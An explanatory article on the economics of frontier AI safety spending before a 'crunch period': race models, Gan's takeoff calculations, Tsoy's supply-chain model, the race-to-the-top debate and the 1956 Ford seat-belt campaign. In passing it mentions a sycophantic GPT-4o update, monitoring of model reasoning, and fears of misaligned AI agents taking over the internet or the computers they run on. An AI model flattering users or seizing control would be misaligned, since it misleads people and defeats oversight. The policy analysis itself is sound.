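# Incentives for AI companies to adopt safety measures or accept regulation before a crunch period

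## Safety effort, competition and the crunch period

AI safety measures are the steps a company takes to keep its AI models from doing harm, whether through customer misuse, the model's mistakes, or behavior its developers never intended. Companies have their own reasons to take these steps, since unreliable products lose customers and accidents lead to lawsuits. But they also have a reason to do less, because the staff and computers that make one model safer could instead be making the next one more capable, and a rival may be using its own that way. This conflict is sharpest at the frontier companies, which train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Many writers on AI risk, and some leaders of these companies, expect most of the danger to fall in a short period of very fast progress. The timing of a company's safety spending may therefore matter as much as the amount.

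### Kinds of safety effort and what they cost

Safety effort is the staff, computing power, money and time that a company puts into testing, safeguards, security, alignment research and monitoring. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems, and on whether they will hold a model back when something looks wrong. Each kind of effort takes something different from the company:

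- Testing establishes what a model can do before many people have access to it. Companies publish scores on hacking tests, for instance, when they release a model. Tests use up skilled staff and computing power, and if the company waits for the results, a finished model earns nothing in the meantime.
- Safeguards are barriers around a finished model, such as classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. They can delay sales. Anthropic kept some newer models from general release until its classifiers improved, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company.
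- Security keeps outsiders from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports. The bill comes mostly in engineers' time.
- Alignment research looks for ways to make models behave in line with human values and intentions. It competes with capability research for the same people and chips. In late 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than a hundred others were to follow.
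- Monitoring means watching models at work, for example by reading the written reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, described the cost in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. People who check everything slow the work down, and people who stop checking hand the AI systems the power to take over.

The economist Li Gan's paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI companies that each divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Chips used for one purpose are unavailable for the others. An illustrative scenario in the paper assumes that half the computing power goes to capability research, 45 percent to customers and 5 percent to safety research. These shares are not based on any company's accounts.

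Writers on AI often use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" to mean the revenue, capability or time a company gives up to make a system safer. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue.

Companies recover some of this cost through sales. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer can switch to a competitor, so a company that prevents such failures has a better product to sell. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to make a pathogen benefits customers much less. It protects people who have no dealings with the company, and honest customers notice it mainly when it blocks a legitimate question. Many measures benefit both customers and outsiders. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully improves the product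 and may also lower the chance that the company loses control of the model. But customers pay for the better product, and there is no reason to expect them to pay for as much risk reduction as outsiders would want.

### A race between two companies

An externality is a cost that one party's decision imposes on others. Factory smoke is the usual example, because the owner profits while the neighbours breathe it. The corresponding problem in AI is shared risk, the harm that one company's development can cause to everyone. The company counts only part of that harm in its decisions, a problem Gan calls the hazard externality. It weighs that part against the speed prize, the commercial gain it expects from reaching a capability before its rivals.

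Suppose that companies A and B compete for a market worth 100, and that each must choose between developing carefully and developing fast. If they choose alike, each gets 50. If only one goes fast, it takes 80 and leaves 20. Each company that goes fast also adds 20 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Multiplying each company's profit by the chance that no catastrophe happens gives these invented but consistent figures:

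| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 64 |
| **A goes fast** | A 64, B 16 | A 30, B 30 |

A's best choice is to go fast whatever B does. It expects 64 instead of 50 if B is careful, and 30 instead of 16 if B goes fast. The same is true for B, so both go fast and expect 30. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by changing only its own choice. The situation is a collective-action problem, because each company does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if both had been careful. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

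When A alone speeds up, B's expected profit falls by 34, of which 30 is business lost to ordinary competition and only 4 comes from the added risk. The table leaves out the public, who would bear most of the loss in a real catastrophe.

The trap depends on how much a company gains by speeding up alone and how much of the danger the companies themselves expect to bear. If a company that sped up alone took 60 of the market instead of 80, it would expect 48 from going fast against a careful rival and 50 from staying careful. Against a fast rival, it would expect 30 from going fast and 32 from staying careful. Doubling the risk that each fast company adds, while keeping the original 80, has a similar effect, because the greater danger to its own business gives each company a selfish reason to slow down.

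Real companies choose repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a mathematical model of two profit-maximising firms that each pick a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and the model weights future profits by the chance of surviving to collect them. Repeated choice lets firms respond to a rival's behaviour, which the table does not allow.

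People in the industry call the bad outcome a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety effort because its rivals do or might. They call the good outcome a race to the top, in which companies match or exceed each other's safety practices to win customers, staff or reputation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as Anthropic's strategy since its founding. A common rule is a limit or requirement that binds every competing company at once. In the example, it would remove the "fast" row and column, so neither company would have to trust the other's goodwill, although somebody would have to check that both obeyed.

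### Where the idea of a crunch period comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom titled the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on AI that far exceeds human ability, "Crunch time". According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom observed that for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, it matters little whether the answer comes now or in fifty years. Questions about AI safety have a deadline, so he thought people should work on them first. At the time, the phrase referred to a whole era. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, thought that era had not begun, and compared work on preventing AI from turning evil to work on overpopulation on Mars.

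Later writers narrowed the meaning of "crunch time". *How do we prepare for final crunch time*, a 2021 essay, uses "crunch time" for the present century and "final crunch time" for the last few months or years before a decisive point. It discusses the claim that researchers would do most alignment work in those final months or years, when they could experiment on powerful systems instead of theorising about them. *Slowing AI crunch time* dates the period to shortly before companies deploy the critical models. It argues that extra time is worth more then, partly because a company can incur the alignment tax only once the model that needs aligning exists. For Cotra, the period begins once AI does most of the research that improves AI. She told 80,000 Hours that the progress people had expected over the next ten, twenty or thirty years might then happen in a year or two, or even in six months.

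The crunch period that matters for company incentives is the months when AI takes over much of AI research, capability rises fastest and most of the risk arises.

The argument for a large speed-up in progress starts from the supply of researchers. People take decades to train, whereas a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They also estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the population of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year. Even that growth changes little while AI contributes only a tiny share of all research. But if AI effort had just equalled human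 effort, at one unit each, the total would rise from two units to about 26 in a year.

More effort does not bring proportionally more progress. Experiments take time and scarce chips, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in fields such as drug development, where reasoning and simulation cannot replace trials. Gan similarly assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of AI research. Progress in his scenario still accelerates steeply, because better models make research more productive. His "takeoff period" runs from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and at full speed it lasts 18 months. The first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Gan assigns three quarters of the total danger to those last three months. He assumed that share, and took the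 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario therefore shows what a crunch period would look like but is not evidence that one is coming.

People disagree about whether the crunch period is coming, and how soon. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Tech Trenches reports that by the end of November he thought no AI system could yet produce the next generation by itself, though one might soon. A year earlier, Cotra had expected slower progress, with AI probably beating the best human experts at every task done remotely from a computer in the early 2030s. Many economists expect no such acceleration, because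 electricity, television and the computer all arrived without raising growth much above 2 percent a year. The views discussed in Cotra's interview ranged from AI adding 0.3 percentage points to growth to an economy growing by more than 1,000 percent a year. *What's going on with crunch time* raises a different doubt, that the important decisions may come in several bursts or may already have been made. The most direct measurement so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in late 2026 that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to AI's own help. A doubling at one company is good evidence that AI has begun to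 speed up its own development, but it is far slower than decades of progress in a year, and nobody has shown that one leads to the other.

### The market in late 2026

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. WPXI reports Amodei as saying that an American company is rarely more than a few months ahead of its nearest American rival, and that the American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He gave these figures to explain why a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model was a substantial sacrifice, so he had some interest in making the race look close.

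In Gan's scenario, a company three months behind an equally fast leader would be only halfway up the capability scale when the leader reached the top. If companies expect such a crunch period, the same lead becomes far more valuable as the period approaches, and the temptation to protect it by cutting safety effort grows too. Cotra argues that even after a clear alarm, slowing down unilaterally would not serve the leader's narrow interest, because a competitor could catch up.

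Much of this could happen before a model goes on sale. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, mainly to write software and do AI research. A model that is good enough at AI research could speed up its maker's progress and bring on dangerous capabilities earlier than outsiders expect, even if it is never sold. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company far enough ahead might keep its best systems to itself and sell products only slightly better than its rivals'. Customers cannot reject a model that is not on sale, and test results published on the day of release come too late to warn of internal use. This is why Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports.

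Companies can promise restraint in advance through if-then commitments or pacing. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply stated safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. Pacing means advancing capability more slowly than is possible, without stopping, so that safety work can keep up. Both promises take effect when they are hardest to keep. Audits, laws and agreements between rivals take months or years to set up, perhaps longer than the crunch period would last, so most of the restraints on companies during that period have to be in place before it starts. Will companies put enough effort into safety beforehand, while the danger still looks distant but rivals look close, and what would change the answer?

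## Safety that customers and employees reward

A company can recoup what it spends on safety when people who can reward it care about that kind of safety and can tell whether the company has provided it. Business buyers, repeat customers, employees and investors can all do this to some degree. But each group sees only part of what a company does, and some of the safety work that would matter most in a crunch period is hard for any of them to see.

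### What buyers, employees and investors can observe

A business considering an AI model can first run it on a few thousand of its own past cases and count the errors, and its security staff can try to trick the model into revealing customer records. Such trials work well for common failures. A fault that occurs once in a hundred uses will appear about ten times in a thousand trials, but one that occurs once in ten million uses will almost certainly not appear. The buyer also cannot check how well the provider guards the model's weights, or how the model would behave if the provider used it to help develop its successor. For these, the buyer has to rely on the word of the provider or an auditor.

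Reputation gives a company a reason to fix failures that come to light after the sale. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, "too sycophantic and annoying". Altman promised fixes, some of them on the same day. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, then tested the repaired model. In his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, he called the results "extremely weird" and concluded that people were still a long way from making AI behave. Users had noticed the flattery in ordinary conversation and got a quick response, but few could check whether the repair had worked. Reputation also matters less to a company that expects a few months of the crunch period to decide the market than to one that expects to go on selling for years.

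Job applicants can read a company's safety policies and research, and ask friends who work there. Employees see much more, such as whether managers shortened a test to meet a launch date. Some leave in protest. Nolan reported that when Adler left OpenAI, he called the race toward artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) a "very risky gamble". After a resignation like this, the company gets bad press and loses a trained researcher. It also loses someone who would have argued for caution at the next launch, so the resignation could either improve or weaken safety.

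Investors see revenue, growth and lawsuits. They benefit from safety work that prevents lost contracts, but much other safety work looks to them like a cost of the kind Anthropic's prospectus warned about. Investors can lose no more than they invested, however much harm the company does to other people.

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, thinks commercial pressure is improving safety because it has given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. He was replying to a man who feared that the same pressure would lead companies to skimp on testing to release more capable models. Rinehart's opinion is reasonable for the alignment that customers notice. But a model could satisfy every customer in ordinary use while its developers still had no idea how it would behave given the chance to take control of the computers it runs on.

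### One provider and many competing firms

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models how much safety ordinary commerce would produce in a simple supply chain, where one provider offers a language model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies that use the model as a chatbot. The chatbot cuts their costs, but it may give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. Tsoy assumes that the agencies bear all such losses, because the provider doesn't fully control how they train and use the model.

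The decisions come in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using it.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Everyone maximises their own profit and foresees how the later steps will go. Each unit that a firm sells costs it

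c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and the second term is the extra cost of accidents. The amounts of safety data are n for the provider and k for the firm. Accidents are more expensive when b is larger, and training reduces them faster when β is larger. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less relevant to travel bookings than an agency's own records. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, 100 examples from the provider do as much good as 10 from the firm. If β is 1, doubling the combined total halves the cost of accidents.

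An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs, so it can profitably sell more, and some of its new customers come from its rivals. Those customers add to the agency's profit but are not new to the industry, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For five agencies whose services are moderately alike (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), with β equal to 1 and little safety training from the provider, Tsoy's formulas put total safety training about 53 percent above the level that is best for industry profit, but about 3 percent below the level that would be best if customers' gains from cheaper services counted as well. Neither benchmark includes the harm that accidents do to customers.

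Adding competitors can weaken each firm's reason to invest in safety, because each firm then sells less and so saves less by making every sale safer.

The provider is in a different position, because its training improves the model for all the firms. Suppose that extra training would cost the provider $6 million and save ten firms $1 million each, or $10 million in total. The provider can recover its cost only through fees, which it negotiates after spending the money. If it splits the gain equally with each firm, it would collect only $5 million, so it decides against the training. The firms would pay more as a group, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem and finds that a legal minimum could raise the provider's effort, though at some cost to profits.

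The shortfall isn't certain, because firms that compete for customers value a safer model more than the industry as a whole does, which lets the provider charge a higher fee. Providers often charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. This raises the firms' cost per sale, so they use the model less. Tsoy finds that a provider that charges a flat subscription instead earns more and invests more in safety.

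In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several providers, where changing provider is costly, competition lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged, so it does not close the gap. Firms that switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, generally end up with less safety training in total, because no provider earns anything by supplying more.

These results concern everyday errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk, so the results don't show whether a market would protect people against it. In the model, accidents rise in proportion to use, training reduces them by a predictable amount, and the firm whose chatbot went wrong pays. These assumptions may not hold for a catastrophe, which could mostly harm outsiders and might come without smaller accidents to learn from. Tsoy also assumes that extra safety data never makes a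 model less useful and that no firm can use AI to drive its competitors out of the market, so no company in the model has to choose between being safe and being first.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks market-like forces can do more than improve reliability. In his "race to the top", a company publishes safety methods that others can adopt, attracts the best staff through its responsible practices, and helps the public oversee the industry by describing risks in detail. The aim is to show that responsible practices are possible and to give other companies a selfish reason to copy them. He stresses that the race to the top doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

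Recruitment is Amodei's main example. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he writes that many came because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. This is plausible because a company that keeps losing researchers for the same stated reason can weigh the burden of adopting the practice against the value of those researchers. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he is describing the success of his own strategy. Records of why candidates declined offers, and of what the rejected companies did next, would test the claim better than his recollection does.

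Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, likes this dynamic but worries that it can mislead companies. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so the company that lost the candidate may get a false impression of how much researchers care about it. Mowshowitz still thinks the effects are usually good.

Practices that rivals have visibly copied provide better evidence. Anthropic published a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards it will apply as its models become more capable. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks too, though these differ a good deal in detail and in how faithfully the companies follow them. Rivals can also criticize the company that went first, as when Noam Brown of OpenAI publicly faulted the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out dangerous ability at AI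 research.

Companies can be slow to copy each other's safety practices. Adler pointed out in April 2025 that Meta's safety framework had appeared 17 months after Anthropic's. If one company introduced a practice at the start of Gan's 18-month takeoff, a company as slow as Meta would adopt it only in the last few weeks.

Companies sometimes match a rival's safety commitment quickly. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. According to Mowshowitz, the companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A company can match a rival's announcement in a day, but providing full access takes longer, and outsiders have trouble checking whether it has happened.

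Adler's main objection is that even if every good practice spread quickly, pressure to be safer wouldn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Suppose that four companies each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, that a fifth has a 10 percent chance, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 13.5 percent. If the four careful companies halve their risk, the total falls only to 11.8 percent. If the fifth company instead lowers its risk to 1 percent, the total falls to 4.9 percent. A race to the top has most effect on companies that want a reputation for safety, but the largest reduction in shared risk may have to come from a company that doesn't want one. Adler therefore wants minimum safety practices as well. Amodei's view is similar, and he has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete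 solution.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Amodei more sharply about the downside of leading. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the company in front, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example then encourages other companies to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. He considers even the best current practices woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think improving them justifies a faster race, especially since a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that a company can do so, but expects its example to have less influence.

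The disagreement is about how much influence a company would lose by being second, and how much sooner dangerous capabilities arrive because it insists on being first. Amodei cites several occasions when, he says, Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead. Those sacrifices are some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but they don't show how fast its rivals would have moved if Anthropic had stayed behind them.

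### What car buyers paid for

Cars provide a much longer record, and safety should be easy to sell in cars because people who buy a safer one protect themselves and their families. In September 1955 Ford began advertising its Lifeguard Design for 1956 models. Stronger door latches, a safer mirror and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash were standard, and buyers could add seat belts and padding. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent and set aside a third of the total to promote safety.

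Ford's 1956 safety campaign is famous as a failure. According to The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry for one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell." Ford scrapped the safety package the following year, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022).

The sales figures don't support this story. Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that Ford's factory sales of passenger cars fell by 25.5 percent in 1956, while sales across the industry fell by 26.6 percent. Ford's share of new registrations rose slightly, from 27.6 to 28.4 percent, even though its main competitor, Chevrolet, had restyled its cars and Ford had hardly changed its own. Ford reported that 45 percent of its 1956 cars were ordered with padding and that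 one buyer in seven ordered belts, although another count in Ronan's study gives 11.2 percent for belts. Even the lower figure is well above the 4 percent of customers who ordered power steering in its first year. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, testified that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month faced demand for 1,000 a day. According to Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, the equipment continued through at least the 1959 model year, though Ford had toned down the publicity by then.

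For a few months, Ford and General Motors (GM) were in something like a race to the top on safety. GM, the market leader and owner of Chevrolet, had earlier decided not to offer seat belts, but by late autumn 1955 it was selling them as an option. In January 1956, after Chevrolet had pulled ahead in sales, Ford's management ordered its publicity staff to play down safety. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and other critics claimed Ford had another reason, which was that GM executives had pressed it to stop because talk of crashes put people off driving altogether. Ronan repeats this claim without settling whether it is true.

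The campaign was more successful than its reputation suggests, but most buyers still declined the belts. Ronan estimates that only 5 to 7 percent of all buyers of 1956 cars chose them. Belts and padding together cost $25 at Ford, which believed that belts in every vehicle could halve the 40,000 annual road deaths. Many drivers thought they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car, though researchers at Cornell University had found that this more than doubled the risk of significant injury. Those who did want belts had trouble choosing good ones. When Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tested 39 brands in early 1956, two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards, and shoppers couldn't have told which by looking. Similarly, a business choosing an AI model can't detect failures that are too rare to appear in a trial.

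Congress passed a federal car safety law in 1966, and the government later required belts in new cars. Such a mandate covers buyers who would have refused to pay for belts and manufacturers that would not have offered them, but it doesn't make anyone wear them. Ronan attributes 200,000 unnecessary deaths to the ten-year delay after Ford's retreat, but that figure depends on the assumptions that Ford's estimate was correct, that every car would have had belts, and that every driver would have worn them.

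From 1979 the government also crash-tested new cars and published the results. It ran the frontal test at 35 miles an hour, against 30 in the legal standard, so buyers could compare how well cars performed beyond the legal minimum. They could not have judged this by looking at a door latch. GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by Congress's audit office, describes the later system, in which cars earn one to five stars for protection in frontal and side crashes and for resistance to rolling over.

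Evidence that crash-test scores changed what people bought is mixed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which runs its own crash tests, surveyed dealers after it introduced a new frontal test in August 2012. *Survey of Volvo dealers about effects of small overlap frontal crash test* reports that sales of the Volvo S60 rose 41 percent from the week before its good result to the week after. *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* reports that after a later round of tests, sales of the Subaru Forester rose 14 percent while those of the Jeep Patriot fell 2 percent. In IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, the institute's president said that "safety sells." However, these figures come from dealers who chose to report them and cover only one week before and one week after the results, and the institute had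 an interest in the findings.

*Crash test dummies* looked at whole markets instead and found that broadcasts of the institute's tests on the television programme *Dateline* moved neither market shares nor share prices. Yet injury claims closely followed the ratings among cars of the same class, so the tests did reflect real differences in safety. The study suggests that the way the programme presented the tests may partly explain the lack of reaction, and that consumers already had a roughly accurate idea of how safe the cars were.

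*A Market Systems Analysis of the U.S. Sport Utility Vehicle Market* notes that ratings also give carmakers an incentive to design for the published test, although about 98 percent of frontal crashes in the United States happen at speeds below the test's. If customers chose AI models by a published safety score, AI companies would have the same incentive to work on what the test measured. This would improve safety only to the extent that the test resembled the real danger.

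Even a perfect crash rating of this sort would describe only how well a car protects its occupants. Heavy cars tend to protect their occupants well but are dangerous to everyone else. For a driver in a car of a given weight, being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40 to 50 percent. The buyer of a heavy car pays for the protection, while people in other cars bear the added danger. Customers of a powerful and reliable AI model are in much the same position.

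## What a company gains from speed and how much of the risk it counts

In the two-company example, a company that sped up hurt its rival both by taking business and by adding risk, but the figures were invented and each company could choose only two speeds. Gan separates these two effects for companies that can choose any speed, and asks which does more to make competitors go faster than they would if they decided together.

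### The value of a month

Each company in Gan's model picks the share of its computing power that goes to capability research and keeps to that share throughout the takeoff. Safety research always gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. A company that picks a smaller share for capability research finishes later, but halving the share from 50 to 25 percent only lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to about 22, because the company's stock of chips doubles every six months.

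Delay can both reduce and increase the risk of a catastrophe. Safety researchers learn something every month, so a slower company knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each new level of capability. But it also spends longer at each level with a dangerous model in use. If the researchers learned nothing, delay would only make a catastrophe more likely.

Gan measures the danger as cumulative risk, which adds up the risk over time. A risk of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative risk of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe during that year is slightly lower, about 11 percent, because each month's risk counts only if no catastrophe has already happened. A cumulative risk of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Gan assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe for companies that put half their computing power into research, which corresponds to a cumulative risk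 of 1.39.

The value of a month, V, is the fall in cumulative risk from one more month of delay. Slowing from 50 to 25 percent research lowers cumulative risk from 1.39 to 1.08 over about four months, so V averages roughly 0.075, or 7.5 percent a month. V is highest in the first of those months. At 50 percent research, a further month lowers cumulative risk by 10.8 percent through extra safety knowledge and raises it by 2.6 percent through longer exposure, which leaves V at 8.3 percent after rounding. That month would lower the probability of a catastrophe from 75 to roughly 73 percent. In Gan's baseline, V shrinks as companies slow down, because the knowledge they have already gained has removed much of the danger.

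### When another month stops being worth it

Whether a company waits depends on what the extra month costs it. Suppose three companies will each own a business worth $100 billion at the end of the takeoff, unless a catastrophe destroys them all, and one of them will also win a speed prize of $300 billion. The dollar amounts are illustrative, but they match Gan's assumption that the prize is half of the industry's final value. If the companies are level, each has a one-third chance of the prize, for an expected stake of $200 billion.

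Under a common rule, all three slow down together. One of them still wins the prize, only later, so a month's delay costs no more than the interest on the money. Gan sets the discount rate, r, at 3 percent a year, or 0.25 percent a month. Waiting pays as long as another month lowers cumulative risk by more than that, so the best common speed is the one at which

V = r

Now let the companies choose separately, but award the prize by lottery, so that nobody gains by being early. A company that waits another month still loses 0.25 percent of its stake. However, it reduces only the danger from its own models, and with N companies these carry one Nth of the industry's risk. The month therefore protects its stake by only V/N. It stops slowing down when V/N = r, which is the same as

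V = Nr

For three companies this is 0.75 percent a month.

In a race, the prize goes by contest instead. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a given rival by e^κ, where κ measures how strongly the market rewards arriving early. Gan's baseline value for κ is 0.075, so a month's head start multiplies the odds by 1.08 and a year's by 2.5. If three companies are level and one of them gains a month, its chance of winning rises from 33.3 to 35 percent. This adds $5 billion to its expected prize, or 2.5 percent of its stake, and all $5 billion comes from its two rivals. The general expression for this gain is κ(N−1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The company weighs the discount rate and this gain together against V/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

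V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

With Gan's numbers, that is 0.75 plus 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

A racing company that has reached this point would give up $0.5 billion in interest and $5 billion in expected prize money by waiting another month. The lower risk would be worth $5.5 billion to it, so it would gain nothing by waiting. If all three companies waited, they would give up $1.5 billion between them and gain almost $50 billion. Multiplying every amount by the chance of surviving to collect it would not change the comparison.

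The table gives the results for a whole takeoff. The third row describes companies that compete for the prize but fully count the danger from their own research. Gan doesn't report how long their takeoff lasts, but his formula for arrival dates gives about 37 months.

| | Fall in cumulative risk that justifies another month (%) | Computing power for research (%) | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
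|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |
| Separate choices, no speed prize | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Speed prize, own risk counted in full | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| Race | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |

The common rule in the first row nearly halts capability research for more than five years. A government might not tolerate a delay that long. If the rule can postpone arrival by at most 12 months, the companies do best to put 7.7 percent of their computing power into research, which gives a 30-month takeoff and a 47 percent probability of catastrophe.

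Even the common rule only maximises what the companies expect to own. It leaves out the lives of people outside the industry, which would be a reason to go slower still, and the benefits customers would get from having better AI sooner. Companies take a similar view of catastrophe in their financial documents. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, partly because these could expose the company to product liability and damage its reputation. One would expect this in a document written for investors. The people running a company can care about more than its stake, and at Anthropic they are unusually free to do so because the seven founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes.

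### Which of the two forces does more

In Gan's baseline, competition raises the probability of catastrophe from 6 to 75 percent. Removing the speed prize while companies still count a third of the risk lowers the probability to 12 percent. By this measure, the speed prize accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points that competition adds, or 91 percent of the increase.

The speed prize accounts for much less of the gap when the order is reversed. If each company first starts counting all the danger from its own research, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the speed prize then lowers it to 6 percent, and this second drop is 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the speed prize accounts for about 65 percent of the gap.

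The private gain from speed and the undercounting of risk multiply each other. A company that counts one third of the risk behaves as though every private gain from speed were three times as large. If saving a month is worth 2.75 percent of its stake, it will give up that month only if cumulative risk for the industry falls by at least 8.3 percent. Either force alone supports little research, so a policy that removed just one of them would slow the companies in Gan's model a great deal. The share of the race attributed to commercial rivalry therefore depends on which force is considered first, and no single percentage is correct.

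The split also depends on how dangerous the takeoff is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. A racing company would then take another month even if that cut cumulative risk by only 1.7 percent. The speed prize accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second, an average of less than half.

### What Gan assumed and where the fit fails

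The 75 percent probability is the AI Futures Project's judgment, taken from the same worked example as the 18-month takeoff. Gan notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, gave the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. The 25 percent case uses an estimate by Samotsvety, another group of forecasters, of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have produced medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these estimates, which also cover futures without one.

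Gan also derived the strength of the contest, κ, from an assumption. He assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, then looked for the value of κ that would make this their best choice. The speed of the race is therefore an input to the model and isn't evidence that real companies would go that fast. The model does show that impatience and the uncounted risk are too weak to explain such a race, since together they account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percent. Gan attributes the remaining 7.5 to the speed prize, but prestige, or a founder's conviction that rivals can't be trusted with powerful AI, could explain it instead.

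In some scenarios, no value of κ reproduces the assumed speed. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and the uncounted risk are enough to push companies past 50 percent research without any prize. At a probability of 10 percent, V is 0.63 percent a month, less than the 0.75 percent a company would require even in a lottery. Applying the researchers' medians directly to a takeoff would suggest that companies hardly need a speed prize to race.

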